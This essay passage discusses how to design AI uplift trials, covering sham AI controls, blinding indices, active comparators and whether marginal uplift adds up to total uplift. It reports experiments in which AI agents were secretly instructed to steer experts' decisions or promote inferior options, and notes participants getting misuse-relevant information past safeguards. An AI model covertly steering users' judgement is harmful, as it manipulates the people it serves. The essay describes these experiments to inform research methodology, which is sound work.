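People may mind being denied AI less if they think access was assigned fairly. In the model by Aldashev and colleagues, people put in more effort when they feel kindly treated, and they judge kindness by what they think the organiser meant to give them.

Each person chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Her success is her productivity multiplied by her effort, and productivity is 1 with the treatment (here, the AI tool) and ½ without it. Effort has a cost equal to its square. Someone with no feelings about her assignment does best by setting her effort at half her productivity, which is 0.5 with the tool and 0.25 without. Feelings about the assignment change this to:

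effort = productivity × (1 + kindness) / 2

The organiser's kindness to a participant is the payoff she believes the organiser intended for her, minus the payoff she would consider neutral. The neutral payoff lies between what people get with AI and what they get without it.

If the organiser assigns people to groups privately, participants who don't believe the assignment was random hold the organiser responsible for the outcome, even if it was random. Those without the tool think the organiser meant them to have the worse payoff, so they see the organiser as unkind and try less hard. Those with it feel favoured and try harder. Both reactions inflate the trial's estimate of the tool's benefit.

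In a public lottery, the organiser has given everyone the same chance, and participants blame luck for the result. Kindness is then equal in the two groups, so their efforts rise or fall together and most of the bias disappears. Solving the equations for a trial in which half of the participants get the tool gives these efforts, here multiplied by 100:

| Method of assignment | With the tool | Without it | Difference |
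|---|---|---|---|
| No feelings about assignment | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Private assignment | 55 | 23 | 32 |
| Public lottery | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Public lottery among people who feel entitled to the tool | 46 | 23 | 23 |

Private assignment exaggerates the difference in effort by more than a quarter. In the first three rows, participants regard an even chance of getting the tool as fair. In the last row, the payoff they regard as neutral is nine-tenths of the way from the control group's to the tool group's. Being given only a chance of the tool then seems unkind to everyone, including those who get it. Effort falls by the same proportion in both groups, but the tool group loses more in absolute terms, so the trial slightly understates the benefit. The sizes of these effects depend on productivity figures that Aldashev and colleagues chose for convenience, so only the directions are informative.

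Aldashev and colleagues' real examples are less persuasive than their algebra. In a programme for homeless drug users in Birmingham, Alabama, cocaine relapse rose by 11% among those who received only the usual care. The programme's researchers thought demoralization might have contributed, but people in that situation can relapse for many other reasons. Aldashev and colleagues also blame demotivation for the low harvests of Tanzanian farmers who knew they had traditional seed. Bulte and colleagues' explanation, that farmers work harder where they expect a better return, also fits those harvests.

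The model assumes that people don't know they are in an experiment and think the organiser wants everyone to succeed, which fits AI trials badly. Under that assumption, people can express resentment by doing poor work. But a biologist in an uplift trial probably knows that researchers will compare her with people who have AI. If she resents the company that makes the AI, poor work would only make its product look better, and she could spite the company more effectively by writing an excellent protocol. Resentment could then lead to the same extra effort as rivalry.

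A visible draw is still an easy precaution. Hong and colleagues' statistician used a public source of random numbers, but in this model a public source helps only if the participants know about it and trust it. Organisers can also promise the control group access to the AI afterwards. Aldashev and colleagues warn that in development programmes, people who expect a benefit later may change their behaviour while they wait for it. The promise carries less risk in a short trial, because a biologist with three days to write a protocol can't put the work off until she has the AI.

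## Sham AI tools as a control

A visible draw or a promise of later access may ease control participants' disappointment, but they still know they are working without AI. Researchers could try to hide this by giving them a sham tool, described as working AI assistance but without the capability being tested. If everyone believes they have AI, nobody has a reason to feel left out or to compete with the other group, and optimism about AI should affect both groups' scores about equally.

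### What a sham has to do

Control participants must expect as much from the sham as the AI group expects from the real system. The sham must give them no useful help, and it must not make their work worse than it would be with no tool at all. If expectations match, the two groups' reactions cancel out and the trial measures:

observed uplift = undisturbed uplift − effect of the sham on control scores

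Take the biologists from the earlier example, who average 60 points with AI and 50 without it, and suppose that those without AI earn 5 points an hour for ten hours. The undisturbed uplift is 10 points, but the estimate depends on what the sham does:

| What the sham does | Control average | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 10 |
| Gives help worth 6 points | 56 | 4 |
| Gives wrong answers that cost 5 points | 45 | 15 |
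| Takes up two hours | 40 | 20 |
| Takes up two hours and costs 5 points in wrong answers | 35 | 25 |

A sham can therefore distort the estimate more than the bias it is meant to remove. In the open trial with an enthusiastic AI group and a disappointed control group, the estimate rose only to 17.

People accept wrong answers from an AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer difficult questions or decline to. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the advice answered more questions but gave about a third as many correct answers as those without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made them follow the advice less. If a trial had used this AI as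 its sham, a real system that didn't help would have appeared to triple the number of correct answers. A sham for biologists wouldn't be wrong every time, so it would do less harm, but it would still make the real system look better than it is.

### Three candidates

| Sham | Equal expectations | No useful help | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search engine that supposedly adapts to the user | Unlikely if the AI group has a chatbot | Yes | Yes |
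| Weak model under a strong model's name | At first | No | Doubtful |
| Chatbot without knowledge of the field | Until the first specialist questions | Only partly | Only if it admits what it doesn't know |

The placebo-AI experiments used tools that were described as adaptive but did nothing, and these often raised people's expectations. In a biology trial, researchers could give the control group a normal search engine and say that an AI was adjusting the results to each person's project. But a scientist who volunteered to try a powerful new chatbot will expect less from a search page. This sham could work only if each group knew nothing about the other's tool, and even then researchers would need to ask everyone before starting what score they expected.

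A weak model presented under a strong model's name looks more convincing because it can hold a conversation, but its answers also change the control group's scores. Suppose its good answers add 6 points and its bad ones subtract 4. The control group then scores 2 points higher, and the estimated benefit of the strong model falls from 10 points to 8. Researchers could correct for this only if they knew the net effect, and measuring it would require a third group with no tool. Those participants would know they had no tool, so the comparison would mix their reaction to that with the effect of the sham.

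Some evidence suggests that people can overlook a weaker model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four versions of the market, each employee had an even chance of being represented by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 or the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average but rated their deals no fairer. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of these versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, not far from an even split. However, the employees judged only finished deals and didn't work with the agents during the negotiations, whereas a biologist in a trial would question her model for hours.

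A developer could make a sham chatbot by leaving virology out of a model's training data or by instructing an ordinary model to withhold it. The sham could still organise notes and edit text, so a trial that used it as the control would measure only the benefit of the virology knowledge, which is worth knowing but is less than total uplift. The sham might also make up answers to specialist questions. Having it refuse them would be safer, and believable, since commercial models already refuse some questions about viruses. But after a few refusals, the control group would no longer expect much from it.

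### How medicine makes shams convincing

Surgeons have taken elaborate steps to disguise sham operations. Wartolowska and colleagues describe surgeons who asked aloud for instruments they didn't need, splashed salt water on a patient's knee, or pressed a shaver without its blade against the kneecap. In trials of vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a broken vertebra, staff opened a container of cement so that patients in the sham group would smell it. These steps seem to work. In the placebo-controlled surgical trials that Wartolowska and colleagues analysed, only about 4% of patients withdrew, with similar rates in both groups.

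These disguises work because the patient is often sedated or behind a screen and has nothing to do. An expert in an AI trial is more like the surgeon, who has to use the instrument. Wartolowska and colleagues acknowledge that trials can't always blind surgeons. One trial did, using identical devices for inserting an implant into the palate, some of which the manufacturer had supplied empty.

A convincing sham may have effects of its own. Critics of the vertebroplasty trials pointed out that the sham procedure included an injection of local anaesthetic, which may itself have relieved pain. Trials of hyperbaric oxygen therapy, in which patients breathe oxygen in a pressurised chamber, have a similar problem. *Precision hyperbaric oxygen therapy* (Simayijiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials for brain injury have struggled with both blinding and the effects of the sham pressure.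 Patients would notice if the pressure didn't change, but a change large enough to feel may also affect the body. Similarly, a sham chatbot good enough to be believed is likely to be useful.

The best precedent for deceiving experts comes from colonoscopy, where AI programs alert doctors to polyps on the screen. Open trials had found that doctors detected more polyps with such a program, but doctors who know it is running may also search differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) therefore gave the control group a sham system in a double-blind trial, *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*. AusDoc's *AI beats gastroenterologists in adenoma detection* reported that doctors using the real program still had a higher detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. But these programs only raise alarms, which are much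 easier to imitate than a conversation about virology.

Some later trials haven't followed this example. *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*, a 2025 trial of another detection program, stated that blinding the doctors wasn't feasible because the tool was interactive. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), the doctors also knew whether they had the AI.

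*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) reports a double-blind trial of the chatbot Woebot. For two weeks, 81 people used a version with generative AI and 79 used one that followed fixed rules. Both versions used the same friendly character. The rules-based version was itself a working self-help program, so the trial measured the effect of adding generative AI, not the effect of having a chatbot at all. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have given trained scientists a sham chatbot for work in their own field.

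### Why experts would probably notice

The longer an expert uses a sham AI tool, the more chances she has to notice that it is a sham. The AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial averaged 23 prompts per four-hour session, which would be 92 in 16 hours at the same rate. Suppose each answer independently has a 5% chance of revealing the sham. Then 31% of participants (0.95^23) would still be fooled after four hours, and under 1% after 16. Even at 1% per answer, about 60% would have noticed after 16 hours.

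Real suspicion doesn't build up so neatly, and there is evidence that people can be slow to notice bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people discussed ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, with an AI adviser. Advisers secretly instructed to promote an inferior option raised the odds that users preferred it roughly 5- to 8-fold, yet 76% to 87% of their users called them helpful. Experts may notice bad advice sooner, because a virologist can compare an answer about cell culture with years of her own experience, whereas few people know the fitness tracker market well.

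A virologist who catches a mistake by the sham tool may conclude only that AI is worse than she had heard. Even though she still believes the tool is real, the sham has failed, because she now expects less from it than the AI group expects from theirs. If she realises the tool is fake, she also learns that she is in the control group, and she may resent both the deception and the lack of AI. Yonis, Dean and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating blinding challenges in complex intervention trials*, cite a warning that participants who realise they aren't getting the treatment may withdraw, leaving the groups unbalanced.

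Suppose half of the control participants in the earlier example realize their tool is a sham, and each becomes discouraged and scores 8 points less. The control average falls from 50 to 46, and the estimated uplift rises to 14. This is the same error as in an open trial where every control participant is disappointed and scores 4 points less, but the researchers may believe the sham has prevented it.

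### Testing whether blinding held

Researchers can ask participants which tool they think they had. In 2004 the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed an index that summarises the answers for each group:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ number of people in the group

People who answer "don't know" count only in the total. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equal in number, as they would be by chance.

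Suppose 40 people use a sham AI tool. At the end, 24 think it was a sham, 6 think it was real and 10 don't know. The index is (24 − 6) ÷ 40 = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.68, which means many of them had seen through the sham. In a control group of six, like the one in Anthropic's trial, 3 might think it was a sham, 1 might think it was real and 2 might not know. The index would be 0.33, but the interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.93, which is compatible with anything from fairly good blinding to almost none.

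An index near 0 in both groups is the usual sign of success, but a sham can also succeed when nearly everyone believes they have the real AI:

| Result | Index in AI group | Index in sham group | Beliefs in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people can't tell | 0 | 0 | The same |
| Most people think their tool is real | 0.80 | −0.80 | The same |
| Most people guess correctly | 0.55 | 0.45 | Very different |

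Participants who guess that their tool is real are correct in the AI group and wrong in the sham group. The balance between "real" and "sham" guesses is therefore the same in both groups when the two indices add up to 0, so researchers should check the sum as well as each index.

People can still have suspicions when the index is good. The index for the blinded farmers in the Tanzanian seed trial would be about 0 even if many of them leaned towards thinking they had modern seed. Asking them for the percentage chance that they had modern seed would reveal this.

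The timing of the question also matters, because by the end people may guess from how well the work went. If the real AI is very good, its users will guess correctly because it helped them, even if the disguise was perfect. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking early as well as late, but if participants haven't heard that a sham is possible, asking will suggest it. In that case, it is better to ask everyone at intervals what score they expect, which also directly measures whether the sham has kept expectations equal.

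### Deceiving professional participants

The most convincing sham requires researchers to lie to half the participants by telling everyone that they have a working AI system. Participants can't properly consent, because some might refuse to spend three days with a useless tool if they knew about it. Researchers could instead tell everyone in advance that some people will get a tool without its full capabilities, and explain afterwards who had which. This is more honest and still treats the groups equally, but it makes everybody doubt the tool. The AI group might then use a good system less than they would in ordinary work, and the trial would underestimate its benefit.

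Some surgical researchers shortened the sham operation because they thought a longer one would be unethical, although a shorter procedure is easier to recognise as a sham. Developers must similarly decide how much of an expert's time to waste, but they should at least ensure that the sham doesn't cost her money. If pay depends on the score, control participants should compete only with one another or receive a flat fee. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic hid from its employees which model represented them until the end, but the only goods actually exchanged were those traded in a version of the market where Opus represented everyone, so nobody lost money because of the weaker model.

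Researchers have to use the debriefing to reveal the deception and correct any errors participants learned from the sham tool. A biologist could repeat a wrong step in her own laboratory, so researchers would have to keep a record of the tool's answers and go through the errors with her. They also have to wait until the last participant has finished before debriefing anyone, because specialists in a small field talk to one another.

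Letting people withdraw their data once they know about the deception is fair, but it can bias the estimate just as dropout does, for example if the control participants who did worst are also the angriest and so withdraw more often.

Deception also makes later trials harder. Few people have the training for a demanding virology task, and those who have worked with a fake tool may doubt the next one even when it is real. METR struggled to recruit software developers willing to do half their tasks without AI, and a chance of spending days with a fake tool is unlikely to appeal to them more. An AI developer that plans to test each new model on experts from the same small pool therefore has a strong reason not to use shams.

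### What researchers can hide

Researchers can't easily hide from participants whether they have AI, but they can hide details of the AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) studied 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. All the participants used the same kind of AI coding agent. They didn't know that, for each decision in the task, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The German news site KIberblick reports that they worked for about an hour with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 (*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026). Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for the assigned option, but to remain honest and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

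The practitioners had to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the analysts' options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. If they followed the agent equally often in both directions, they chose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative. The difference, 72 percentage points, is the effect of the agent's lean and matches the estimate Herdağdelen and colleagues report. For the final recommendation, the effect was only 17 points and could have been due to chance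 (p = 0.069). But the agent's leans on the analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Participants seem to have remained blinded, since KIberblick reports that none suspected the agent's position had been fixed in advance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments. A fixed position was easier to hide than a sham tool would have been because both options were defensible, so an expert who checked the agent's reasoning would have found nothing wrong with it.

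The trial was limited to one task with invented data, the participants were new to farming, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. The agent's instructions also made it argue for one side more consistently than an ordinary agent might. But the 72-point effect is far too large for these weaknesses to explain, and is strong evidence that an agent can steer experts' judgement without their noticing.

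Reactions to assignment can't explain the effect either. Everyone had a working agent and nobody knew about the leans, so neither result of a coin flip gave participants more reason for optimism or disappointment. Trust in AI may have made all participants easier to persuade, but it can't explain why they moved in the direction set by the coin flip.

Researchers can use the same method to test other features that users can't see, such as more cautious advice, unprompted counterarguments, or information about a particular technique. They can't measure the total uplift from AI this way, because every participant has AI. Suppose experts score 60 with one version and 56 with another. The versions differ by 4 points, but the total uplift from the better one is 10 points if the experts would score 50 without AI, and 2 points if they would score 58.

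The lean trial also included some people who worked without AI, but their results are not a reliable measure of total uplift because the comparison was neither randomized nor blinded. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with AI, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the group without AI was 11 people who had chosen to work that way. They may have differed from the other 50 in skill or habits, and they knew they had no agent.

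A trial can combine a comparison hidden from participants with one they can see, as long as readers interpret the two separately. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), researchers randomly assigned clinicians to one of three kinds of AI advice without telling them about the other two. Each clinician also decided one randomly chosen case with no advice. Because clinicians didn't know about the other kinds of advice, differences between the three can't come from reactions to being assigned one rather than another. Such reactions could still affect the comparison with unaided decisions, because clinicians could see when the advice was missing and may have thought harder about that case.

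## Comparing one AI system with another

Researchers can give every participant a working AI system and vary only its version, its safeguards or the tools attached to it. This avoids both a fake tool and a group without AI, because the comparison group has an active comparator, meaning a real, useful tool. For example, half of the biologists in a trial might use this year's model and the other half last year's.

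In a trial that compares two AI systems, nobody has to work without AI, so fewer people should feel left out or want to prove that they can manage alone. Recruitment should also be easier, because the developers who stayed away from METR's second trial, or withheld tasks from it, mainly objected to working without AI.

A biologist who uses the newest model every day may still be disappointed to be assigned an older one. She can also consult the newer model at home, and researchers would struggle to detect this because they already expect to find AI-written text in her work.

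The design measures marginal uplift, the difference between one AI system and another:

observed marginal uplift = undisturbed marginal uplift + reaction to having the new model − reaction to having the old model

In the earlier example of experts who score 60 points with one version and 56 with another, the marginal uplift is 4 points. If they would score 50 with no AI, the total uplift from the first version is 10 points, but a trial without a control group can't measure it.

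A difference of 4 points is also much harder to detect than one of 10. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly:

participants per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting the total uplift takes 16 people per group, and detecting the marginal uplift takes 100. Few specialties could supply 200 trained biologists. With ten people per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 9 points either side of the estimate. Switching a small trial to an active comparator may therefore remove a bias of a few points but still leave the estimate too imprecise to show much.

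### METR's pilot with two Claude models

Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud tried the design in a METR pilot published in November 2026. They randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. Because the task was fixed, participants could not hold back the work they least wanted to do with the weaker model.

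Each participant had eight hours, counting only time spent actively working on the task. This is a sensible way to count because some people in METR's second developer trial did other work while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to interpret.

Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. METR reports this as a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8). This is a ratio of working times, not of the script speeds the two groups achieved.

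A speed-up of this kind depends on the level of performance at which researchers compare the groups. Suppose Opus 4.6 users cut the script's running time by 50% after five hours, then got stuck and reached only 52% after eight. If Fable 5 users reached 50% after four hours and 52% after 4.4, the speed-up would be 1.25 at the 50% level and 1.8 at the 52% level. Comparing the groups at several levels would show whether the advantage was steady or came from one group getting stuck.

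Participants' reactions to their assignment could also affect the figure if they knew which model they had. For example, if both groups were equally motivated, Fable 5 users might need five hours to match the other group's final result, a speed-up of 1.6. If some Opus 4.6 users lost interest because they had the older model, their group's final result would be worse. Fable 5 users might then match it in 4.4 hours, which would raise the speed-up to 1.8. If Opus 4.6 users instead worked harder to make up for their model, the speed-up would fall.

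METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts. The pilot is good evidence that researchers can compare models on a fixed task without asking anyone to give up AI. It is weaker evidence about work such as protocol writing, where participants can't run the result to see whether the last change helped.

### Why both groups must expect the same improvement

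Psychologists met this problem in studies of brain training and similar programmes. In *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) argue that an active control is better than a no-contact control but doesn't by itself rule out a placebo effect. Researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the treatment only if both groups expected the same improvement. They write that psychologists had almost never made sure of this.

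Daniel Simons points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Placebo Effect Largely Ignored in Psychological Intervention Studies* that people who spend ten hours on a brain-training program know what kind of training it was and can form expectations about what it will improve. Suppose one group plays a memory game and another does crosswords for the same amount of time. Both may expect to benefit, but the first group expects a better memory and the second a larger vocabulary. If the researchers then test memory, only the memory-game group has reason to expect a higher score.

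Expectations therefore have to match on each outcome that the researchers compare. Suppose experts think one AI model is better at experimental design and another is better at clear writing. Two groups, each given one of the models, might both expect to score an average of 70 on a 96-point rubric. But the group with the first model may expect 40 points for design and 30 for writing, and the other group the reverse. The equal totals would hide this difference, which could bias the comparison of design scores, for instance if the second group gives up sooner on a hard design problem.

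A model's name alone can create such differences. An expert may have read that one model did well on virology questions, or may assume that a higher version number means better advice. Even if the researchers don't name the model, she may recognise one she uses every day by its phrasing, its layout or the way it declines a request.

Unequal expectations bias a result only if they change what people do. In the short experiments with AI tools that did nothing, expectations changed performance very little, if at all, though they could have a larger effect in a 16-hour task. Matching expectations is a safe way to rule out the bias, but a trial that hasn't matched them may still produce the right result.

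Simons told the Illinois News Bureau that placebo effects can help, but he didn't want schools to change their curricula for benefits that come only from expecting to improve. A developer would likewise be wrong to treat a gain that comes from enthusiastic reviews as evidence of a more capable model.

### Hiding which model participants have

Researchers can hide a model's identity with much less deception than a sham tool requires. They can truthfully tell participants that they will use one of several capable AI models and will learn which one afterwards. The models would run in the same plain interface under neutral names, ideally with a different code name for each participant so that colleagues can't work out the groups by comparing names.

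Several other clues need attention:

| What could reveal the model | What researchers can do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives its own name | Instruct it not to, and filter the name from its answers | Few |
| One model answers faster | Delay the faster model | Removes a real advantage |
| Familiar phrasing and layout | Give both models the same style instructions | May change the quality of the answers |
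| Knowledge of recent events | Give both models the same web search | May hide a real difference in knowledge |
| Different refusals | Use the same safeguards for both | Impossible if the trial is testing safeguards |

Some evidence suggests that masking can work. Practitioners who used an AI agent in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't suspect that it had a fixed position, though they all used the same model. Professional testers of Claude Fable 5 couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a less capable one under the same name, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt, and the system refused some flagged prompts and sent others to Claude Opus 4.8, the less capable model. But the testers were running benchmarks, and an expert who spends two days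 with one model has more time to get to know it.

Before the trial, researchers can test the disguise on experts who won't take part. Each expert talks briefly to both models and guesses which is newer. If the experts can't tell the models apart, 20 of them have only about a 2% chance of making 15 or more correct guesses. Fewer correct guesses would be only weak evidence that the disguise works, because even if experts could pick the newer model 70% of the time, a group of 20 would make fewer than 15 correct guesses more often than not.

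During the trial, researchers can ask participants which model they think they have and what they expect to score on each part of the task. This is most useful just before the first prompt, when any difference in expectations must come from the name, the instructions or rumour. Later guesses, as with a sham tool, may reflect only how good the answers were. But a participant who recognises the model by its style and then relies on its reputation is reacting to which model she was assigned. Asking participants to explain their guesses can help separate the two cases.

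Researchers also need to know which model answered each prompt. Suppose they compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on a biology task, and safeguards send half of the Fable 5 group's prompts to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 would raise scores by 4 points more than Opus 4.8 when it answers every prompt, and the benefit is proportional to the share of prompts it answers, the measured difference falls to 2 points. That is accurate for the product as the public gets it, but it understates the underlying model's advantage by half.

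A model can also change during a trial. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that what was supposedly the same model began refusing more requests after an update that removed access to the earlier version. If such an update affects only one of the two models being compared, the difference between them changes partway through the study. The practitioners wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions throughout a study.

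### Biology trials that compared models or safeguards

Most uplift studies compare AI with no AI. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, 15 were randomized trials with at least one group that had an LLM and one that didn't. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices has this design. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) has it too, although it used several models. In that study, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87) on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

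In Zhang's study, LLMs working alone often did better than novices who had their help, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. A new model's advantage on a benchmark may therefore shrink or disappear when people use it, and researchers can't work out marginal uplift from the models' own scores.

Anthropic has run the closest thing to comparisons of models used by biologists. In its virology protocol trial, the group with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than the group with Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 group probably worked earlier, with what was then Anthropic's newest model, so its members had little reason to be disappointed. But if the groups worked months apart, the organisers can't have assigned people to them at random, and the difference may partly reflect who was in each group.

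An earlier Anthropic trial tested two models released together. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) If both ratios use the same control group, its score cancels out:

(Opus 4 score ÷ control score) ÷ (Sonnet 4 score ÷ control score) = Opus 4 score ÷ Sonnet 4 score

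The result is 2.53 ÷ 1.70, or about 1.5. Disappointment or rivalry in the control group can distort both of the original ratios but not this one. The ratio could still be wrong if participants knew which model was supposed to be stronger.

The cancellation fails when the control groups differ. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model than Opus 4, had a lower uplift ratio, 1.97, in Anthropic's November 2025 round. This doesn't show that the newer model helped less, because the two figures come from different participants and control groups, and probably from different tasks.

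For safeguards, the most direct precedent is a 2024 Anthropic trial, which the same list describes as having three groups and 30 experts. It included the standard version of Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to answer requests the standard version would refuse. The third group presumably had no Claude. The trial found no significant uplift, but with about ten experts per group it could have detected only a very large difference, and Claude 3 was far weaker than current models.

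*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) evaluates what biology assistants do instead of how well people work with them. Two set-ups using Claude Opus appeared to distinguish between acceptable and risky requests. The paper attributed this to the provider's own system, because the additional safeguard changed the results by −4.3 points in one case and 0.0 in the other. In a trial with people that compared a bare model with a model plus an outside filter, researchers would need the same care to avoid crediting the filter with refusals that the model would have made anyway.

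Zhang reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards. The figure is a useful warning, but it relies on participants' own judgement and doesn't show how much better they would have done without safeguards. To measure that, a trial would have to randomly assign participants to the same model with its safeguards on or off. Participants would notice refusals, and some might get frustrated and stop early. Their lost effort would be part of the safeguards' effect, provided they didn't know that other participants had an unrestricted version.

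### Whether marginal results add up to total uplift

In the example with scores of 60, 56 and 50, the new model scores 4 points above the old one, and the old model scored 6 points above no AI in an earlier comparison. Adding the two differences gives the correct total uplift of 10 points.

That calculation uses undisturbed scores. Now suppose participants know which tool they have, and react as follows:

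| | No AI | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed score | 50 | 56 | 60 |
| Reaction to assignment | −4 | +1 | +3 |
| Score in the open trial | 46 | 57 | 63 |

The new model now appears to beat the old one by 6 points, and the old model appears to beat no AI by 11. These add up to 17 points, the same difference a direct open comparison of the new model with no AI would give (63 − 46), so splitting the comparison into two steps has removed none of the bias.

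Masking the models' names helps only with the first step. If it makes people react equally to the two models, the first step is 4 points and the sum is 15. The remaining error of 5 points comes from the second step, where people with the old model know that they have AI and the control group knows that it doesn't. Every chain of comparisons that ends in "no AI" has a step like this, even if all the earlier comparisons are masked.

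The sum also assumes that the old model helps people equally in both trials. But people tested six months later are more used to working with LLMs, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. Suppose practice has raised scores with the old model from 56 to 58, while scores with the new model are still 60. The second trial then shows a gain of 2 points, and adding the earlier 6 gives 8 instead of 10.

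The score without AI can also change as people lose practice at working unaided. In an illustration from *cyborg evals*, a post about software engineers on the discussion site LessWrong, a task that took 8 hours without AI in 2024 now takes 20. If an old model cut the original 8 hours to 6 (a speed-up of 1.33) and a new model cuts those 6 hours to 4 (a speed-up of 1.5), multiplying the two gives a total speed-up of 2. Comparing the new model directly with no AI today would give 20 ÷ 4, or 5. The figure of 2 applies to people who are in practice at working without AI, and the figure of 5 to people who aren't.

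Gains may not add up when a task has several stages, because a better model helps only at the stages where poor advice was the obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the records of Hong and colleagues' trial to see where the novices with LLMs had failed. One task was to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and join them into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. Of the 60 novices who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right joining method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

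Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If better advice had got all 60 novices past the first stage, and the bench success rate had stayed at 12 in 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, because novices who chose the wrong DNA may also have been less skilled in the laboratory. Either way, the new model's benefit would depend on the bench success rate, which a written comparison of the two models can't measure. Adding a marginal result from a planning exercise to a total result from a laboratory therefore has no clear meaning.

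Even if all these assumptions hold, chaining makes the estimate less precise. If each of two independent steps has a margin of error of 6 points, their sum has a margin of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points.

METR's results can't be combined, even imperfectly, to estimate how much Fable 5 speeds up work compared with using no AI, because the two comparisons share no condition. The 1.8-fold speed-up comes from comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, while the early-2025 trial compared older AI tools with no AI.

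Including a group without AI in the same trial keeps changes over time from biasing the comparison, but that group may still react to knowing it has no AI. The extra group may cost less than expected. An account published by METR puts the cost of the novice laboratory trial at $1.9 million, most of it fixed, and describes adding another model once participants have joined as straightforward. But each extra group leaves fewer people in the others unless the researchers recruit more. Adding a model after the trial has ended is much harder because it means finding new participants, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees explained.

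### Which decisions need which comparison

A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know its marginal uplift if people can already get a similar model and will still be able to later. For misuse, the new model should be compared with the best system an attacker could realistically use, with whatever safeguards that system has in practice. That may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, rather than the developer's own previous product. It matters whether the older system will stay available because a company can withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall downloaded copies.

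| Decision | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a new model when similar ones are available | New model against the best available alternative |
| Whether a laboratory should pay for an upgrade | New model against the one it uses now |
| Whether a safeguard reduces misuse | Same model with and without the safeguard |
| Whether a laboratory should adopt AI for the first time | AI against its present way of working |
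| How much AI has added to the overall risk of misuse | AI against no AI |

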